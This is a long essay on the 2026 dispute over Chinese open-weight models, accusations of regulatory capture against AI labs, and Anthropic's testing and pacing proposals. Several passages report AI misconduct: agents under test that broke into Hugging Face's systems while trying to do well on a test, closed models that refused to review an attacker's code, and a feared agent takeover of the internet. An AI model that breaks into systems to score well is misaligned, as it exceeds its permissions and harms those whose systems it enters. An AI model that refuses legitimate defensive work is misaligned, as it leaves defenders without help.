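On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a new group, wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 startups to ask for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* quotes one member, Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, as saying "There'll be hundreds of companies that instantly die." He added that a ban would be great for Anthropic, because everyone would have to spend money there. Doshi was arguing against a ban, so his estimate deserves some suspicion, but he would know what his company pays for models.

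Two days later a group of companies published an open letter titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, joined X to promote it. The copy that Nvidia hosts, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, whose businesses differ a good deal:

- Nvidia, Dell, IBM and Microsoft sell hardware, computing services or both.
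- Meta, Mistral, Reflection, Arcee AI and Black Forest Labs develop models and have released open ones or planned to.
- Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, Box, ServiceNow, CrowdStrike and Telnyx sell software or services to which they can add AI models.
- Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Emergence Capital invest in startups.
- Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation, Arena and the American Innovators Network host, test or promote open technology, or lobby for smaller companies.
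- Mariana Minerals is a mining company.

OpenAI and Google added their names on 25 July, according to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) also includes Amazon and SpaceX. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 signatories by 2 August.

Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. In a reply published on 27 July, Amodei agreed with much of the letter but doubted that open weights make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

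OpenAI's signature complicates the charge, since a company that wants the government to eliminate open models would not normally sign a public letter against restricting them. But OpenAI had little to lose by signing. Reporters had written about its absence, and the letter allowed for legal action against unlawful copying, OpenAI's main complaint. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported earlier in the month that both labs were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models.

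### What the signatories argued

The letter, which never mentions China or Moonshot, opens with the argument that startups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. Many American companies already do so. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports figures from a congressional investigation published in November. In August, 60 percent of American usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token, the small unit of text developers charge by. That is the widest gap the investigators found, and it is far larger than the 40 percent discount Axios reported for K3. The investigators did not calculate what it costs a company to run an open model on its own machines.

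The second argument is about competition, which the signatories expect open weights to create among model developers and among suppliers of chips, cloud services and applications. Ball had written in June, in an essay that Willison (2026) excerpted, that a lab makes its money in the few months after it releases a model, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. He was complaining about government delays to American releases, but the same reasoning implies that a closed lab would earn more if the government removed some of those competitors.

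Under Salop and Scheffman's theory, a ban on Chinese models would suit a closed lab better than a testing rule, because the ban would add nothing to the lab's own costs and any resulting rise in price would be profit. How far prices rose would depend on whether American open models could replace the Chinese ones. The congressional investigators doubted this because they found no American open-weight model competitive at the price and performance customers wanted.

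The signatories also want customers to keep control of their data and to be able to change suppliers. In June, government export controls had forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks, which showed American companies the risk of depending on a closed model. Nobody could have taken a model on a customer's own servers offline that way, but the customer would still rely on the developer for the next version. In a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, the two chairmen warn that Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support, that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's best models.

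The signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability that they can inspect and adapt. A recent example came in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. American closed models refused to examine the attacker's code, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to review more than 17,000 actions, as The Next Web reported. The example shows that a defender can need an open model, but it doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

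The signatories add that closed models aren't safe merely because they are closed. Intruders can breach them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If most of the economy relies on a handful of them, each becomes a single point of failure. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the claim that being closed doesn't make a model safe, since the agents involved ran on a closed lab's models. The concern about single points of failure is an argument for having many suppliers, which could all be closed. Open weights are an easy way to get many suppliers, though a thousand products built on one popular open model would also share its flaws.

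The last argument concerns distillation, which Willison was surprised to see the signatories defend. They describe it as a common way to improve and test models, and ask policymakers to deal with unlawful extraction through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks rather than sweeping restrictions". Kratsios had written something similar two days before, and Amodei also supported targeted measures. The disagreement is about what a government would do in practice. An agency can't tell from a model's weights whose outputs the developer trained it on, so it may have to act on suspicion if it wants to punish distillation. Axios reported that advocates of open models feared restrictions on models that developers had built independently.

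The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that prohibition is the wrong response and want protections against demonstrated harms. That answers a proposal to ban open models, but not Anthropic's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model before release. The signatories never specify whether such a test would count as one of the "premature restrictions" they oppose. If it would, they are asking the government to wait for harm before acting, even though released weights can't be recalled.

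### Whom a developer can cut off

The main safety argument for closed models is that their developer can cut off a user who does harm. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, replies in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that this power comes from the contract between a lab and its customers, so it applies only to customers. The criminals and terrorists whom Amodei worries about "were never customers". Krikorian counts two million open models on Hugging Face, many small enough to run on a laptop. Most of the labs that release the best ones are outside American jurisdiction, and no American rule can withdraw these models.

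Krikorian's argument is right about models that people have already downloaded. The US government cannot delete every copy of K3, so a ban would mainly stop law-abiding American companies from using it. Amodei conceded this in his reply, and added that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. The argument is weaker for a model whose weights have not been released. While the most capable model is closed, an attacker who wants its help has to become a customer, perhaps under a false name, which gives the lab a chance to notice and block him. Open release removes that chance, whose value depends on how far the best open model trails the best closed one.

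Krikorian also offers a financial explanation for the dispute. According to Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report, open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4 percent of the revenue. He calls that gap "the prize". As models become cheaper and easier to swap, he expects the money to go to whoever controls the software around them, which determines what an AI product can access and remember. He thinks the big labs are trying to lock customers into their versions of that software.

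Price alone could explain the two figures. Open models are cheap or free, so they would collect a small share of revenue even if no lab had lobbied. The figures do show how much the closed labs could lose if their paying customers switched. Krikorian also says that the loudest safety arguments arrived around the time models became cheap, though he doesn't claim a conspiracy. That timing is doubtful, because Amodei helped justify withholding GPT-2 in 2019 and warned senators about large open models in 2023.

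### Restrictions that fall short of a ban

Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, thought people arguing over a ban were overlooking most of the danger. In Techdirt (2026), he paraphrased Anthropic's position as opposing a ban on open-weight models while wanting to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed tighter controls on chip exports, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of capable models, open and closed.

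Masnick accepts that chip controls aren't aimed at a business model, but he objects to the other two proposals, punishing distillation and mandating testing. He argues that testing would detect a dangerous ability however the developer had produced it, so punishing distillation as well would add no safety benefit and only "kneecap cheaper competition". He supports testing in principle but thinks a legal mandate can turn it into expensive paperwork that only the largest companies can afford. An open developer could then be unable to release a competitive model even without a ban.

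Masnick's point about distillation is the stronger one, but he doesn't address Amodei's stated reason, which was to keep the Chinese state from catching up with the United States. A safety test can't do that, because China doesn't have to submit its models to one. Readers who share Amodei's fear of China will therefore think the measure serves a purpose that Masnick denies. But that purpose is national rivalry, which is hard to separate from the commercial rivalry between Anthropic and Moonshot.

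Events after July tested Masnick's broader prediction. A White House official had dismissed reports of a ban as "baseless speculation". In early August the administration finished a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. It does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. If the closed labs were trying to capture this policy, they failed, because the review procedure applies to their models but not to those of their open-model competitors.

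Congress and the agencies then targeted Chinese models in particular. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not put any developer of those models on the Entity List over distillation. A listing might have had less effect than people feared. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025, but Hugging Face could still use Zhipu's model in July 2026.

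Two bills in Congress would go further. One, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would keep the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers and any "derivative model", including models distilled from theirs. An American startup that fine-tunes Kimi could therefore lose its military customers. Zhou expects such rules to discourage companies from using Chinese models even in their non-government work. Neither bill had become law when Zhou wrote, but a separate order had already banned DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies.

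In November the Treasury and the White House science office discussed making companies disclose publicly that they use Chinese AI. *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, cites three people who said officials hoped this would discourage its use without new restrictions. Sacks had attacked Ball in July for a similar idea. Two days after the story, the chairmen of the two House committees published their report. They recommended a ban in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, but not across the whole market. They also proposed a national programme to build American open-weight models.

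Cursor, a coding tool whose developer had built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, had already told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported. That sounds like the ban-like effect that Masnick feared, but Cursor also had a commercial reason to switch, because SpaceX had bought it in August and develops its own Grok models.

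The measure with the largest effect may be a Commerce Department rule that Masnick didn't much object to. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires licences for some overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu's next flagship model was already late, and one source thought the rule could push it into 2027. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. Reuters' sources, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, also blamed the delays on defences against distillation, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built without needing a new law.

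By early December, Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models, and American companies could still download and use them. Masnick was right that a government can weaken open competitors without banning them. The autumn's events give less support to his claim about the two measures he objected to, a distillation law and a testing mandate, because Congress had passed neither by then. American companies had not yet been scared off in large numbers either, since the three most popular models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese.

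### What the supporters of open models gain

Defenders of open models have commercial interests too. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) wrote that everyone who spoke out against the ban had a business reason to prevent it, though she thought some of the concern was probably genuine.

Nvidia's interest is the largest. Anyone who runs a capable model needs chips, so free models bring Nvidia more customers. The closed labs are among its biggest buyers, but they are also developing their own chips, and Forlini suggests that users of open models could eventually replace them as customers. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection, the American open-model developer that signed the letter. Chinese developers also matter to its sales, since Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres full of Nvidia chips. According to Associated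 Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026), Huang resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to head a company suspected of diverting such chips to China.

Microsoft rents out computing power, so it can charge for running an open model whoever trained it. But it also owns part of OpenAI and would lose something if customers abandoned closed models, so its signature is less obviously self-serving than Nvidia's.

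Palantir sells software that connects a customer's data to a model, and cheaper models leave more of the customer's budget for Palantir. In July its chief executive, Alex Karp, complained that charging for AI by the token had "gone completely wrong". Palantir then announced that it would work with Nvidia on custom open-weight models for government agencies, according to AI Central.

Venture investors gain in a similar way. Startups that pay less for models need less capital and are more likely to make a profit, which raises the value of the investors' shares. Y Combinator signed both July letters. Before the dispute, Andreessen Horowitz's *Asserting American leadership in open source AI* had argued that whoever supplies the open models others build on can influence the direction of the whole technology. Sacks also invests in AI companies, so his warnings about regulatory capture match his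 financial interests as closely as Amodei's warnings about open models match Anthropic's.

Meta released a new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, in August, so a general rule against open weights would still hurt it, as in 2023. But a ban on Chinese models alone would remove Muse Glimmer's strongest free competitors. The same is true of Reflection and of Nvidia's Nemotron models. If these companies cared only about selling their models, they might have stayed silent about Moonshot and asked for protection. The letter suited them either way, since it did not mention China and asked for public spending on computing and training data that American developers could use.

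Some people who defend open models have nothing to sell. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, an academic who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research", because researchers can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones. He has a professional interest in free models, but no company profits from his opinion. His objection would stand even if every signatory had written to Washington only for money.

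## The case that labs use safety talk to avoid binding rules

Other critics also accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, but want more binding law. Many are academics and campaigners who work on privacy, discrimination and labour. They argue that the labs' voluntary pledges, safety research and warnings about future danger encourage governments to put off rules that courts could enforce. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes an aggressive campaign to portray AI rules as needless bureaucracy, alongside a total reversal of American federal policy and a growing reluctance to regulate in Europe. If these critics are right, the labs do influence policy, as open-source advocates say, but they use that influence to avoid binding rules rather than to obtain them.

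### How safety research could hold off a law

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that AI companies can use technology they present as protective both to avoid laws and to change them. They take this distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 study of file-sharing networks. A company can avoid a law by designing its product so that the law doesn't reach it or is hard to enforce. Changing the law, for Wu, mainly meant lobbying.

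One way to avoid privacy law is to train models on synthetic data, which is generated by a program rather than collected from people, and then argue that the law doesn't apply. Google made a related argument about the European Union's draft AI Act. It wanted developers to prioritize privacy-enhancing technologies, and said that doing so would make it difficult to "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements" in the draft.

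The main example of labs using safety talk to change a law is the evaluation, a test of whether a model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that commits the company to adding safeguards if a model gets certain test results. According to Yew and Judge, the labs call the tests rigorous when explaining why people can rely on these policies, but call the science "nascent" when governments consider making rules. OpenAI used the word in 2023, in response to a government request for comment. In 2024 Amodei wrote of California's SB 1047 that the young state of the science "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Governments then pay for more research, which makes the voluntary policies look more scientific and a law look less urgent.

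Both descriptions can be honest. A company that finds a flaw in its own test can replace it next month, while a legislature that has written the test into law may take years. But labs could make this argument indefinitely, because the science of a technology that changes this fast will always be young. A lab that makes it sincerely would eventually have to accept a binding rule. Anthropic has at least moved in that direction. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and proposed in 2026 that the government be able to block models that fail independent tests. Endorsing a proposal commits a company to little until a legislature passes it, but a company that wanted to postpone binding rules forever would be very unlikely to make the 2026 proposal.

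Yew and Judge have better evidence that the voluntary system requires little of the companies. When Anthropic published its policy in 2023, it assured customers that the policy would not change current uses of its Claude models or disrupt their availability. Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests the labs' models, often doesn't publish its results or disclose whether a company acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Outsiders then have to trust both the company and the institute. Yew and Judge compare this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated.

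The critics' evidence shows that safety work can help a company argue for lighter rules. It doesn't establish whether the company did the work for that reason, and the critics don't claim that the tests and safeguards fail to protect anyone.

### OpenAI and the European Union's AI Act

The best-documented case of a lab working against a binding rule is OpenAI's lobbying of European Union officials. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), published on 20 June 2023, described this lobbying using documents that *TIME* had obtained through freedom of information requests. Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency five weeks before the article appeared, and had spent the month before it touring world capitals and calling for global regulation.

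The documents showed that in 2022 OpenAI had repeatedly argued that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems, which people can use for many different tasks, as "high-risk", a category that carries strict duties. Some retellings exaggerate the request, such as Today's General Counsel's *OpenAI Begged for AI Regulation and Then Lobbied to Water It Down* (2023), which claims that OpenAI asked for its general-purpose systems to be left out of the Act altogether. Several amendments that OpenAI proposed later appeared in the text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* notes that a final round of negotiations was still to come.

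OpenAI's argument had some merit, because a hospital and a greeting-card company can use the same model, and the danger depends largely on what they do with it. IBM's Christina Montgomery made a similar case to the Senate when she asked for rules on particular uses. The reply is that the hospital can't see how OpenAI trained the model and can't fix it, so a law that regulates only the hospital puts the duty on the party least able to meet it. In an interview for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Kevin Wei and three colleagues, a policy executive at a European think tank listed this shift of duties from developers to their customers as an example of weak regulation.

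The case for capture is about half complete by Carpenter and Moss's standard. OpenAI clearly meant to change the Act and acted on that intention. It is harder to show that OpenAI caused the change, because other companies were also fighting the regulation of general-purpose AI. The same European interviewee said industry accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023. Whether the change harmed the public depends on the unsettled argument about the hospital.

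The episode, which critics mostly cite as proof of hypocrisy, could also fit sincere concern. Altman proposed licences for the most powerful systems, while the dispute in Brussels also covered products that OpenAI was already selling. An executive who sincerely fears future systems could want strict rules for those and light rules for today's, but so could a cynical one who expects the strict rules to apply only to systems that are always a few years away. Nobody can tell which motive is real until the more powerful systems arrive. By May 2025 OpenAI's models were far more capable, yet Altman had come to oppose government approval before release, and critics can fairly count that against him.

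### What policy experts said

Wei and colleagues studied how common such influence is in the United States. Because most lobbying happens out of sight, they interviewed people who watch it. The 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, were with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Four were with Europeans. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

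| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as meetings and dinners with officials | 13 |
| Funding and ties in academia | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Agenda-setting, or deciding which problems and remedies officials discuss, comes closest to the charge that safety talk crowds out law. An AI ethics researcher complained that attention to generated text and images allows police, military and surveillance uses to be ignored. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details, where officials are outmatched. A think-tank executive thought voluntary commitments, such as Anthropic's safety policy and the pledges companies made to the White House in 2023, in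 effect set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that self-regulation can often be beneficial.

These figures show how many experts thought a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small and not random. Leaving out lab employees kept the companies from shaping the answers, but it also meant that nobody interviewed spoke for the companies.

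Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition, the main worry of open-source advocates. One of those experts thought the labs weren't trying to use regulation to keep out competitors because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. Another, an economist, thought the idea of regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Both spoke a year before DeepSeek released R1, and cheap open models have since given the labs much more reason to care about competitors.

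Wei and colleagues also supply the main defence against the accusation they studied. Like Carpenter and Moss, they call a policy captured only if industry influence turned it against the public interest, so lobbying that fails or produces a good law isn't capture. Most of their interviewees did not think that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many worried about the industry's influence. The interviewees also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about which policies count as failures.

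Governments also need information that the companies have. The former congressional staffer remembered a hearing with people from a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired officials who used to work on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress useful information mixed with claims that suited their employer. A legislator who refuses to listen to such people misses the useful information along with the self-serving claims. Wei and colleagues would rather give governments their own technical staff, fund research independently of the industry, and bring in other groups before anyone drafts a bill.

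### Counting capture in the news

Abeba Birhane of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and six co-authors took a different approach and looked for capture in news articles. They presented the results at a computing conference in Montreal in June 2026. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss press reports, and the group combined what it found with earlier research on industries such as tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. The result was a list of 27 mechanisms in five categories:

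- Direct influence on policy covers lobbying, private meetings outside lobbying rules, political contributions and economic threats against governments.
- Conflicting involvement covers people who move between government and industry, companies that help write rules without a legal mandate, and officials who own stakes in companies they oversee.
- Market influence covers setting standards through a consortium or a monopoly, recruiting smaller organisations to oppose a policy, and economic threats against competitors.
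- Elusion of law covers disregarding laws, misinterpreting them, relocating labour or development, exploiting countries with weak rules, retaliating against whistleblowers or authorities, and bribery.
- Epistemic and discourse influence covers sponsoring events, funding research, public campaigns, hype, playing the victim, playing down harms, speculative studies, "ethics washing", governments that adopt the industry's framing, and passing off private interests as public ones.

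The team then applied the list to 100 articles. It drew 25 at random from a set of 100 that researchers had shared in a private forum because they were about regulation and capture. The other 75 came from Google News searches covering three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which included the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The searches returned 24,629 results. The team kept only articles from Reuters, which it considered the most reliable outlet, filtered the headlines by keyword and then by hand until 181 articles remained, and sampled 75 of those.

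Two members of the team read each article separately and labelled the mechanisms they saw. They chose exactly the same labels for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. One reader had labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence startup as economic coercion of a government, but the team narrowed that category to explicit threats and removed the label.

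The final count was 249 instances, 79 in the forum articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. Eleven Reuters articles contained none. The two most common categories were "epistemic and discourse influence" and "elusion of law." In the second category, the readers found companies disregarding laws in 17 percent of articles and misinterpreting them in 14 percent. They also found ten high-profile cases of people moving between government and industry, six of them American. In four of the ten cases, officials held stakes in companies while in office.

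The way the team chose articles strongly affected these numbers. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the forum articles but only 3 percent of the Reuters ones. Reuters can't report private meetings it doesn't know about, so the low figure is weak evidence of how much companies lobby. In Wei's interviews, by contrast, 13 of 17 people named advocacy as one of the most important channels. The headline filter also searched for words such as "antitrust", "regulat" and the names of large companies, which favours stories about companies in legal trouble and may partly explain why elusion of law ranks so high.

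Some of the categories also assume what a critic would need to prove. A company "misinterprets" a law if the readers think its lawyers are wrong, although a court might side with the lawyers. A company that calls a rule unfair is "playing victim" even if it is right. And breaking a privacy law, however harmful, doesn't in itself capture the regulator. Birhane and colleagues reply that repeated violations weaken regulators until companies, in practice, escape their scrutiny.

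The researchers acknowledge that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or whether any mechanism changed a law. It shows that journalists have reported a wide range of tactics. The study's readers found about three mechanisms per article in early 2025, up from about two in the earlier periods. This evidence isn't enough to support the conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* led with the comparison to tobacco, drug and oil companies. The comparison fits the tactic of asking for more research before a rule, but it fits less well for a lab that tells senators its own product could kill people, since tobacco companies spent decades denying that theirs did.

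The team also recorded how people in the articles justified resisting regulation, and these justifications offer surprisingly little support for the charge about safety talk. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI might cause a catastrophe. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape, followed by the national interest and competitiveness, which are arguments that any industry makes. Companies that pose as guardians of safety could still be counted under ethics washing.

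The national-interest argument appeals to fear of a foreign country's AI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety oversight and winning the AI race. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned about DeepSeek and asked for relief from state laws. This submission fits Abiri's description better than anything the company said in 2023.

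### Whether both accusations can be true

Open-source advocates say the labs want rules, while the critics in this section say the labs want to escape them. Both can be right about the same company if they mean different rules. A duty to publish a safety policy costs almost nothing to a lab that has already published one, but strict duties on every general-purpose product could cost it a great deal. A lab that cared only about profit would support the first and oppose the second. The former congressional staffer in Wei's interviews similarly suspected that large companies want to make their existing practices law, so that they needn't spend more and their competitors have to catch up.

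The two accusations conflict when they concern a single rule. If OpenAI had wanted to burden smaller developers in 2022, it could have supported the high-risk category, whose duties would have been harder for a small company to meet. Instead, it lobbied against those duties. Either it expected its own costs to outweigh the advantage or it wasn't thinking about competitors, and neither explanation fits a lab that welcomes any heavy rule.

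Critics can call it capture whether a lab supports a rule or opposes it, so a fair critic has to name behaviour that would count in the lab's favour. The obvious candidate is support for a rule that would burden the lab heavily and spare its smaller competitors. Anthropic's support for SB 53 meets only part of this standard, since the law exempts small developers but mostly requires what Anthropic already did. Anthropic's 2026 testing proposal would burden the company heavily, because the government could block its most valuable product.

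Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) helps explain why both complaints arise in this industry. In Longterm Wiki's summary, Metcalf argues that AI safety regulation is particularly vulnerable to powerful incumbents who exploit it for economic or political advantage. Dickinson cites him for three reasons for this vulnerability: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. A company in that position can push to add rules that hurt its competitors or remove rules that hurt itself. Dickinson concludes that lawmakers should be wary of legislating hastily, while Wei and colleagues want governments to rely less on what companies tell them.

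A company that wants fewer rules can benefit from the accusation of regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some business figures who make it, and cite research on Boston, where talk of capture helped legitimise the deregulation of taxis and ride-hailing. Supporters of open models have also lobbied for lighter treatment. Google asked the EU in 2021 to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law exempts free and open-source systems, apart from high-risk systems and a few other uses. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, joined Mistral and then pushed for a provision that would have exempted the company from the Act's requirements. In California, a coalition that included Meta and IBM asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. These exemptions may be good policy, but anyone who calls OpenAI's amendments capture has to explain why lobbying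 for these exemptions was different.

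## The safety advocates' case

In a statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models. He also called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good, because users pay only for the computing power to run them.

### Two fears and three proposals

Amodei's greater fear is that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to secure permanent military superiority or repress its own people. Publishing a model's weights makes no difference to this danger. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trained in secret and gave only to the Chinese army and security ministry.

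His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will act against their developers' intentions. He thinks open weights may increase this danger, since nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he saw no use in stopping American companies from running open models, because legitimate American companies are unlikely to plan such attacks.

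He made three proposals. The first is to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling, because China can't make enough chips to overtake the United States. The second is to deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers get more from the chips they have. He thinks distillation can bring their models within a few months of the best American ones but not past them. The third, which addresses his second fear, is to test every sufficiently capable model before release, open or closed, and to exempt the weaker models that startups and academics produce. He admits that testing would have to be global to work. He thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons, since it has reason to fear them too.

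Amodei agreed with the signatories of the July letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He disputed their claims about safeguards and defence. In biology, for example, he argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants tests to settle such questions for each model.

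This commits him to accepting the release of any open model that passes, which is a real concession to the other side. But a test before release can only measure what a model can do. It can't show who will use the model or how fast they can act, which also affect whether defenders would gain more from it than attackers.

An obvious objection is that all three proposals suit Anthropic's business. Chip controls hold back the Chinese developers who undercut its prices, and may leave more chips for American buyers. Action against distillation protects Anthropic's investment, and the company already tests its own models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* described the three as chokepoints that determine how powerful open models can become.

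The objection is right that Anthropic stood to benefit, but that is incomplete evidence of motive, because Amodei publicly opposed a ban, the measure that would have helped Anthropic's sales most directly, while support for it was growing inside the administration. A cynic can reply that Anthropic would have lost goodwill by campaigning for a ban, and that the three proposals offered much of the same protection with less loss of goodwill. What Amodei wrote is consistent with both readings.

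### The August exchange

In August the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker later wrote that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because it matched Amodei's public messaging. That explains why the rumour spread, but it isn't evidence that Amodei said it.

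On 15 August Amodei replied to Baker on X that society does not have to choose between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely. He argued that fair institutions can spread power too. Courts can feel stuffy and elitist, he wrote, but they protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does. He also thinks that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because models improve as developers spend more on computing. In his view, open weights help a little, but they shift power to whoever owns the most chips.

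His main defence was that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier labs and give smaller competitors an advantage. He cited the exemption in SB 53 and said Anthropic had objected that SB 1047's threshold was too low. The federal tests Anthropic wants would be stricter for the most advanced models. He also supported Hassabis's idea for a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

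If the rules work as he describes, they are a poor way to crush startups, though Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the burden. The exemptions do less for the rivals who threaten Anthropic most, because Google, Meta and Moonshot are too big or too capable to escape a rule for frontier developers. A rule that slows only the most advanced models also lets a challenger catch up with the leader but makes it harder to overtake, because the rule applies to the challenger once it catches up.

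Sacks replied that any new agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China accepted no such delay. Kahn answered that most people are glad that the state licenses drivers, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. His examples show that safety rules and competition can coexist, but a few weeks' delay matters much less to a restaurant, which costs very little compared with a frontier model. Sacks's worry about queues is therefore more serious than his joke makes it sound, especially since the government had kept two of Anthropic's own models offline for nearly three weeks in June.

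Baker had also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI. Amodei replied that ordinary people have suspected for decades that companies and governments are trying to cheat them (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). He wrote that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

### "Go ahead"

On 12 September Amodei went further, asking the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to slow the rate at which it improves its models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with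 similar aims could take over much of the internet.

He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He wrote that studying them then would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if it was used well.

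His plan had three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the evaluators could check whether the lab followed its own safety rules. Anthropic committed to this at once, and he suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as one evaluator. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

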